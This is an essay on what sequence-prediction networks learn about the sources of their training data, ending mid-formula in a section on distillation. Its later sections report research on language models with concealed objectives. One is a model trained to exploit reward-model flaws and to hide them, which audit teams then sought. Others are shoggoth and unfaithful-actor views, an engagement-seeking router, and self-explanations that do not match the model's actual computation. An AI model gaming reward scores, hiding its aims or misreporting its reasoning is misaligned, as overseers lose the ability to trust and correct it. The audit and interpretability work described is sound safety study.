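Networks can converge on a shared representation that doesn't match the source of their training data. To compare a network with its source, researchers choose a source they fully understand, such as a simple random process or a board game, and generate sequences from it. They train the network only to predict those sequences, then test whether it has recovered the parts of the source that the sequences don't show directly. Ordinary text doesn't allow this test because nobody has a complete description of the people and events behind it. Most of these networks were trained with a loss on every token, yet they recovered their sources to very different degrees.

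### Beliefs about a hidden state

One such source is a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, over and over. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three is due next, but can work out the probability of each. Researchers call this list of probabilities a belief state.

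Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each and then sees a 1. Perhaps the 1 was due (probability 1/3), in which case the random bit comes next. Or perhaps the random bit was due and happened to be 1 (probability 1/6), in which case a 0 comes next. Dividing both numbers by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit is due and 1/3 that a 0 is due. Other sequences lead to other belief states:

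| Tokens seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, if η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing the token x changes it to

η′ = ηT_x / sum(ηT_x),

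where each entry of the matrix T_x is the probability that the source, when in one particular state, emits x and moves to another.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. A researcher who knows the source can calculate in advance where every sequence belongs in the triangle, and the pattern of points is called the belief geometry. For another three-state source, Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. This happens because each token moves every point by a fixed rule, and the same rules apply at every step.

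Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer at each position. They then used linear regression to map those numbers to the three belief probabilities. The resulting points closely matched the fractal, even for the 80% of cases they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences and repeated the regression, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method would not produce the fractal from just any activity.

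A second source can show whether a network holds information beyond the next token. Mess3 cannot, because its next-token probabilities already have the same structure as its belief states. The second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between belief states read from the trained network closely followed the true distances (R² = 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for). Differences in next-token probabilities accounted for much less of the variation (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. The regression could recover the geometry only from all the layers together.

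The loss doesn't require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the same source perfectly but does not encode the belief states linearly. Both networks have the lowest possible loss or close to it, so the linear geometry reflects an inductive bias of gradient descent as well as the data. Shai and colleagues also say they tested only whether the belief states were present, not whether the network updates them by anything like the formula above.

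*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that language models given sequences from a hidden Markov model in their prompts encode the belief states linearly, and that changing the encoding changes their predictions. But next-token probabilities are themselves a linear function of the belief state, so the interventions may have worked only by changing the part of the encoding that determines those probabilities. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory identifies which histories an optimal predictor must tell apart, but does not predict how a network will treat sequences unlike its training data. The geometry may help here, since nearby belief states imply similar futures, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains. A network that places an unfamiliar sequence near familiar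 ones with similar futures will predict it reasonably well.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games have far more hidden states. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, but a transcript lists only the squares where the players moved. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorisation can't explain the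 model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. At the seventh layer, a small nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players in turn, linearly encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

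A probe could score fairly well by labeling each square with the player who first placed a disc there, ignoring all flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared linear probes with this baseline. The probe for black and white did worse than the baseline. The probe for the player's own discs and the opponent's was right 98.6% of the time, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

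The network also uses this information. Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output gave a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach. The result on unreachable boards is especially informative because no training example could have taught the network which moves to predict there. Nanda and colleagues changed the represented board by adding a vector to the network's activity.

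It is less clear that the network has a single model of the board. Li and colleagues got the best results by intervening on five layers in a row, because later layers otherwise restored some of the old board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activity to scratch paper on which several layers gradually compute the board while also using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version, which has little room to replay a game move by move. Another group described Othello-GPT's computation as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules. These findings are compatible with the interventions, since many narrow rules can together compute an accurate board, though that board may be less reliable on unusual games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World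 Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven kinds of language model, so the encoding is not limited to one architecture.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks rely on the board when learning something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few examples and examined how it labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves, and should usually distinguish games that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing games with different boards. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84.

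Learning to predict Othello therefore made the transformer no better on the first measure and worse on the second. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. When fine-tuned to output the board, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This test measures how a network learns from new data, not what information its activity contains. A network can encode the whole board and still learn new labels more easily when they depend only on the legal moves.

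### A street map learned from taxi routes

High accuracy on the next token can be very weak evidence that a network has recovered the source of its training sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold up to 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

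The researchers looked for the same problem in transformers trained on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and compass directions. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes through a street map with slightly altered distances, and some on random walks. The main test, called compression, compared two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones. The researchers also forced models to take detours.

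| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe identifies location | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when 1% of moves are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% |

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional errors in the routes do not easily explain this, because a map reconstructed from real routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

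Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the model's activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the encoded location to another intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the right move from the new location. They also correctly predicted which intersection the model would encode next for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the fitting. Another part of the activity, which they call a goal compass, encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left most moves legal but made the taxi much worse at reaching distant destinations.

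The failures came largely from how the model stores and uses the map. It stores thousands of intersections in superposition, so their representations overlap. On long rides still far from the destination, the signal for the current location weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a move that is illegal at the taxi's real location. Such situations are rare in training but common in the tests. In 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, the model had the right location for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Strengthening the location signal throughout raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

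Vafa, Chen and colleagues were right that the model was fragile, but the map they reconstructed did not represent the model's internal map well. Their results and the reply show that legal moves don't guarantee a good internal map, nor do illegal moves prove that one is missing. The repair was partial, reaching 0.69, well short of 1. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) mentions a similar finding in which models represented a situation accurately but lost that representation as they reasoned, and restoring it recovered some of the lost performance.

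### Planetary orbits and two true descriptions

Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

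They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a little data should have been enough if the network had learned Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula in each of five samples, and none resembled the true law, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

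Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

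The number of earlier positions available to a network determined which quantity it encoded better. Networks given 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), while networks given only two encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. This evidence comes from probes, so it does not establish that the networks use either quantity to make predictions.

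The networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately, so better prediction favoured Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues got Newton's only by restricting the network. Both descriptions are true of these orbits, so calling the ellipse an error would be misleading. The difference would matter if a second planet came close enough to disturb the first, because only the force law would still apply. Training on undisturbed orbits would never penalise a network for relying on the ellipse.

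### When the source is a chess player

Chess engines choose their moves by a known procedure. Stockfish, the strongest engine, explores many possible sequences of moves and replies before it evaluates a move. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used it to score every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, producing 15 billion scores. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The largest did not explicitly search through possible moves, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

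A network with a fixed number of layers cannot run Stockfish's long and variable search, so it must approximate the results another way. This is the clearest case of a network copying an agent's outputs without its procedure, although Stockfish remains stronger. Ruoss and colleagues' results don't show whether the network looks ahead internally. The form of the training signal also affects how well the network copies Stockfish. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same scores but trained the network on targets that spread probability over neighbouring scores. This closed the gap with AlphaZero, another strong engine, even when AlphaZero ran 400 search simulations per move.

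Leela Chess Zero's network also learns from a search. Leela plays against itself using a tree search guided by the network, which learns to suggest the moves that the search ranks highest. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the tree search, on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. The network represents each square of the board separately, as a language model represents each token. Activity on the square where a piece would land two turns later had an unusually large effect on the choice of current move. Some attention heads seemed to help the network evaluate the consequences of future moves, and a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

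Training on the results of a search therefore led the network to compute some of what a search computes. But it does so in a single forward pass, whereas a tree search compares many lines of play one after another, and the evidence covers only a few moves along one main line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in some puzzles, preferences the network learned elsewhere override the look-ahead in determining the move.

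Human chess players vary widely in skill, and nobody labels their moves as good or bad. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in transcripts of real games. The model encoded the position of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill, which helps with prediction because weak and strong players make different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the model's activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

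The model could therefore play better than it did when it was just continuing a game. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's premise that a predictor can be more capable than the person it predicts. The skill estimate also works like a belief state that covers the whole game. Shai and colleagues expected something similar in language models, which would have to infer what kind of user they were reading as well as what that user was doing. But Karvonen's experiment doesn't show how the model predicts a weak player's mistakes. It might reason as the weak player does, find a good move and then replace it with a worse one, or rely on statistics about common blunders.

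### When prediction recovers the source

The variety of the training data has the clearest influence on whether a network recovers the source of that data. Beckmann and colleagues' strict test counts an intersection as reliably encoded only if the model reaches 90% accuracy there. By this test, the two taxi models trained on shortest routes encoded only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on Vafa, Chen and colleagues' compression test, but one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced it to play unexpected moves. In both cases the random data were also more plentiful, which probably explains some of the difference.

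Sequences produced by purposeful behaviour show only part of what their source allows. A driver on the shortest route never turns away from the destination, so the loss on such routes never depends on which moves would be possible after a wrong turn. People also write for reasons, so in that respect human text resembles championship games more than random ones, although its subjects and writers vary far more.

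The next-token loss also rewards coarse distinctions before fine ones. During training, the taxi model grouped intersections by their legal moves before it learned to distinguish individual intersections. If later tokens rarely depend on the finer distinction, learning it barely reduces the loss, and the network may keep a shortcut based on legal moves. It can help to add a loss on the internal states, which ordinary dense supervision does not directly constrain. When another random-walk model also had to predict its own next internal state, the share of street connections that Beckmann and colleagues could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%.

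Even with rich training data, a network may recover a source's state but not its procedure. The board, the taxi's location and a player's skill each affect many later tokens, so encoding them reduces the loss on many predictions. Stockfish's search affects the data only through its results, so any calculation that needs less compute and gives nearly the same results has nearly the same loss. A writer's aims and traits, like a player's skill, affect many later tokens, and a good predictor of varied text should often encode them. The way the writer's brain produces the words is more like Stockfish's search, and a network will reproduce it only if its architecture and training make that an easy way to predict the words.

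## What is found inside large language models

Researchers studying a large language model have to take its internal activity apart and work out what the pieces do, because they have no Othello board or street map to compare it with. Some of the most detailed results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic had fine-tuned it as an assistant, so its mechanisms reflect that training as well as next-token prediction.

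### Extracting features and circuits

Because of superposition, a single unit in a large model often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the first. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of ordinary units that processes each position separately. The transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of these blocks using a much larger set of units, called features. Its loss penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so it learns to use relatively few features for each token. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes.

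The researchers then trace how the features affect each other on a single prompt. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for capital cities and 1 from a remainder that the transcoder doesn't account for. Its total input is 8, and half comes from the Texas features. A map of all these effects is called an attribution graph. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so they keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. A group of connected features that carries out a recognisable step is called a circuit.

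The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself, which researchers test by intervening on the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph for this prompt showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step method.

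Replacing Texas with California inside the model gives stronger evidence of representation than a probe could. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes robust behaviour possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The intervention changed the answer to the one the new content implied, which shows that the model uses the information. A probe cannot show this.

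### How much the method leaves unexplained

These graphs leave out a large part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues took an 18-layer test model and replaced all the blocks that their largest transcoder imitates with the transcoder itself. The hybrid predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts, in a sample that excluded the easiest ones. The Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

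To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder is inaccurate, so that the outputs match exactly. These error terms have no interpretation. In one example from the test model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error terms. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that newer methods have made features easier to interpret but have not made progress on the error term, which may be irreducible.

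The imitation can use different mechanisms from the model even when their outputs match. The graphs predicted the relative effects of removing features fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72), but Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of an intervention on the imitation and on the model diverged more with each layer. The method also doesn't show why attention moves information from one position to another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph would show only that "Sally" in the prompt promotes "Sally" in the output.

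Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of their successes. Researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia. The published cases are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in a large model, but they don't show how typical those mechanisms are.

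### Addition by two routes

When Haiku answers 36 + 59, one path through the model uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another path computes the last digit, using features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to promote 95. The last-digit features work like a memorised addition table, which many people also use, but the method taught in school does not include a rough estimate made in parallel.

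When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found the same two paths in the graph for this longer exchange, and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. This is consistent with next-token training, which rewards correct sums and conventional explanations where they appear in text, but doesn't require an explanation to describe how the model produced the sum.

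This is a small example of what the actress argument predicts, since the model describes carrying the 1, as a person would, but doesn't carry it. However, the result concerns a sum done within a forward pass. If the model wrote out each step of a longer sum, those steps could be part of the calculation.

The addition circuit also works on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998. Features are also shared across languages. Haiku used largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and its features overlapped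 more across languages than those of a smaller model.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that large models use separate procedures for similar problems, as their skull-drawing network did for the two halves of a face. These findings are evidence against the strongest version of that idea. But Haiku also had several parallel routes to most answers, and feature methods may find tidy mechanisms more easily than messy ones.

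### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku can represent possible rhyming words before it writes the line that will end with one. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for one that rhymed.

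The researchers then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Intervening in the same way at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it, promoting "like", which sets up a comparison that can end in "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some plans.

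The model therefore represents an outcome several words ahead and chooses the intervening words partly to reach it. This behavior is goal-directed in a limited sense, because the aim lasts for one line and comes from the kind of text the model is writing. Like the clerk's wish to hide his debt, the aim helps to predict the text.

### Whether later losses train earlier preparation

At the line break, the model's immediate task is to predict the first word of the next line, and "rabbit" seems to help little with that. The features could result from pre-caching or be breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues distinguished the two by preventing errors at later positions from training earlier ones, which let them measure how much pre-caching contributes.

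Their artificial task made it useful to prepare for later positions. A two-layer transformer received a random number x at each position. At some positions it had to repeat the current number, and at the others it had to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once, but it doesn't help with the output at that position. Networks with ordinary training learned to compute the sines early. When every position required the sum, their scaled loss was 0.007, while the networks with the blocked path scored 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Networks with ordinary training still computed the sines early when only 1% of positions required the sum, even though about 90% of the sines were never needed.

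The effect was much smaller in language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 on short passages:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Later errors cannot train earlier positions | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The second model kept about 94% of the advantage that the first gained from seeing earlier tokens. In another test, a model received the ordinary model's activity for the earlier positions and had only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy to prepare for later tokens. Pre-caching grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but these models started from ordinary pretrained weights and may have kept features they had learned with the path open.

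Rofin and colleagues found further evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis in Gemma 2, a Google model. They trained linear maps on the model's current activity to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that came more from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features with a direct use.

How much a model encodes about later tokens also depends on the type of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on strings from an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens before they began to write. Models trained to find paths through a graph encoded much more about later steps, even when their only loss was on the next token. Rhyme is more like path-finding, because the end of the line restricts what should come before it. Averages over ordinary text could easily miss planning that happens at a few line breaks.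 Nobody has repeated the blocked-path experiment on a model like Haiku, so it is unclear whether Haiku's rhyme features come from pre-caching, from breadcrumbs or from its later training as an assistant.

### Directions for character traits

A rhyme is a short-lived aim, and the debate over agents concerns longer-lasting traits and goals. In 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* described a way to find representations of traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The researchers have a model respond both in ways that show a trait and in ways that don't, then subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. If the averages for two units were (2, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the difference would be (1, 4). The paper describes the resulting patterns as controlling the model's character traits.

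Interventions support that description. Adding the vector for a trait to the model's activity makes the model show that trait. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that instructions, examples in the prompt and training data can all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. The vector for "evil" also breaks down into finer features, such as ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text that contains examples of them. The model therefore seems to produce an assistant's bad behaviour partly from what it learned by predicting other people's bad behaviour. Similar features are involved when narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour broadly.

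Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), compared the internal activity of several models as they played many characters. One direction in this activity, which they called the assistant axis, separated the models' usual assistant character from most of the others. The assistant was at one end, close to the characters of helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, the models seemed to lose their identity as AI assistants. Emotional conversations could cause a similar shift without intervention.

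Lu and colleagues also limited how far the activity could move along the axis and tested the models on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The share of harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in one model and from 65% to 33% in another, while the models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed little. The axis was also present in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seemed to represent human characters who resemble assistants.

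The axis is present before fine-tuning, which is good evidence that next-token prediction produces an organised set of character representations and that later training uses them. Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than any it learns later, so current methods may find mostly the reused ones.

A vector for malice that changes the output may not be a malicious goal of the network. Yetman's account covers representations of how things are, and he sets aside those that specify what a system is to bring about. A model could represent the speaker as malicious, which is a representation of how things are, and produce malicious text as an accurate continuation. The interventions show that the trait affects what the speaker says, but not whether the network has an aim apart from the speaker's.

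### The persona selection model and its rivals

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a persona selection model to explain where an AI assistant's behaviour comes from. On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People can therefore predict much of what the system does by asking what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues draw much of the proposal from earlier writers, including janus, and say they are unsure how complete it is.

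They compare several views of what else might be present. One takes its name from the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which internet drawings show wearing a friendly mask:

| View | Where the system's aims come from | Is understanding the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network simulates | Yes |
| Faithful actor | Another character plays the Assistant and keeps to the part | Yes, while it stays in role |
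| Unfaithful actor | Another character plays the Assistant and bends the part to its own ends | No |
| Narrative | The story around the Assistant, such as one in which a helpful AI becomes corrupt | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters and so serves an end of its own | No |
| Shoggoth | The network, whose goals may be unlike any person's | No |

The router is the least familiar of these. If later training rewarded a system for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to change character whenever a user's interest drops and to stay with any character that revives it. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

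Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the characters a language model simulates to account for most of its goal-directed behaviour. First, later training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has. Second, pretraining has already produced machinery for simulating people who pursue goals, and adapting it should be easier than building a separate agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Both reasons are claims about inductive bias, so they would be weaker if later training became much longer or rewarded behaviour that no familiar character would show. Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without simulating a character, since networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go by reinforcement learning without human examples.

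These views are hard to tell apart by observation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markings of a conversation, it continued the text as part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with strong goals of its own might show signs of them outside conversations. But a network whose goal applied only in conversations, or favoured accurate continuations most of the time, would behave the same way.

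Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant writing code to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect appeared in many variants of the test but not in the pretrained model from which Sonnet 4.5 was made. The Assistant's preference had therefore affected text that was part of the user's message.

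This counts against a strict operating-system view, on which the coin should be fair. An actor with the Assistant's tastes could also have been writing the user's part. Or later training could have made unpleasant requests less likely anywhere in a conversation, which would not require an agent. Marks and colleagues think these observations give little evidence either way.

Asking a model about its goals is not enough to establish whether it has any. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with a statement that it must not reveal its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a standard example in stories about dangerous AI, and the model's training is unlikely to have rewarded it. The answer is consistent with a network producing a plausible secret for an AI character. Researchers could learn more by looking for an internal representation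 that stays active across unrelated characters and plain text, then changing it and checking whether the outputs in all these contexts move towards or away from the same goal.

### An undisclosed objective and the teams that looked for it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and a larger group of researchers deliberately trained a model to have an undisclosed objective, so they knew in advance what an audit should find. They first trained it on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them.

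The model went on to exploit flaws it had only read about. For example, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to poems followed by a verse about writing them. The researchers never trained the model to add such verses, but it added them more and more often as they trained it to exploit the other flaws. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general strategy of getting high scores from reward models.

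Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

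The result suggests that access to more than outputs helps, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The training documents also described the objective in plain language, so finding the right documents could reveal much of the answer. A goal that arose by accident would not come with such descriptions.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with a transcoder. One feature represented the flaws described in the invented documents. On ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned those flaws. But it was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever their subject, and in only one of the 100 when the same messages were presented without the conversational format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

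The model's preference for chocolate in recipes came mainly from pathways other than this general strategy, apparently because the model had learned that habit directly during training. Two behaviours that served the same objective therefore had partly different mechanisms.

The objective also seems to have belonged mostly to the Assistant. The features that represented it were almost always inactive outside the format in which the Assistant speaks. This fits the persona selection model better than the idea that the network has an aim that persists in every kind of text. It also reflects how the researchers trained the objective into the model, since they rewarded it only in conversations. A different method might have produced a different result.

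Experiments with planted objectives show that a network can have an undisclosed objective and that auditors can sometimes find it. They can't show how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers chose the objective and trained the model until it appeared. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to examine many ordinarily trained models, using a method with a known rate of missed cases.

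### What a failed search would show

A search that finds nothing is strong evidence of absence only if it would probably have found the thing had it been there. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model contains an agent separate from its characters, and a search would detect such an agent 25% of the time and never give a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 16%. If the search would detect an agent 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Lindsey and colleagues place their own method nearer the first case, writing that its failure to find a problem would be only modest evidence of safety because it could easily have missed one.

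The search would also be more likely to find some kinds of agent than others. It would have the best chance with an agent that was active on most text and often changed the output, because the transcoder would be trained on many examples of its activity and interventions could confirm its effects. An agent that used the same features as the characters would be harder to recognise, because its own plans might look like its model of a scheming character. Machinery that was dormant on all of the transcoder's training text would be harder still to find, because a transcoder learns to reproduce only the activity that occurs on that text.

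## Training one model to copy another's output probabilities

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate only the outputs of another, the teacher, whereas a transcoder imitates part of a model's internals. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller versions of large models that cost less to run, but it is also a strong test of how much a network's outputs determine its internals. At each token, the student gets more information from the teacher's probabilities than it could from ordinary text. Researchers can also choose the teacher's knowledge or preferences and then check whether the student has them.

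### A target for the whole vocabulary

In distillation, the target at each position is the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, instead of the single token that came next. The usual loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student,

L = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

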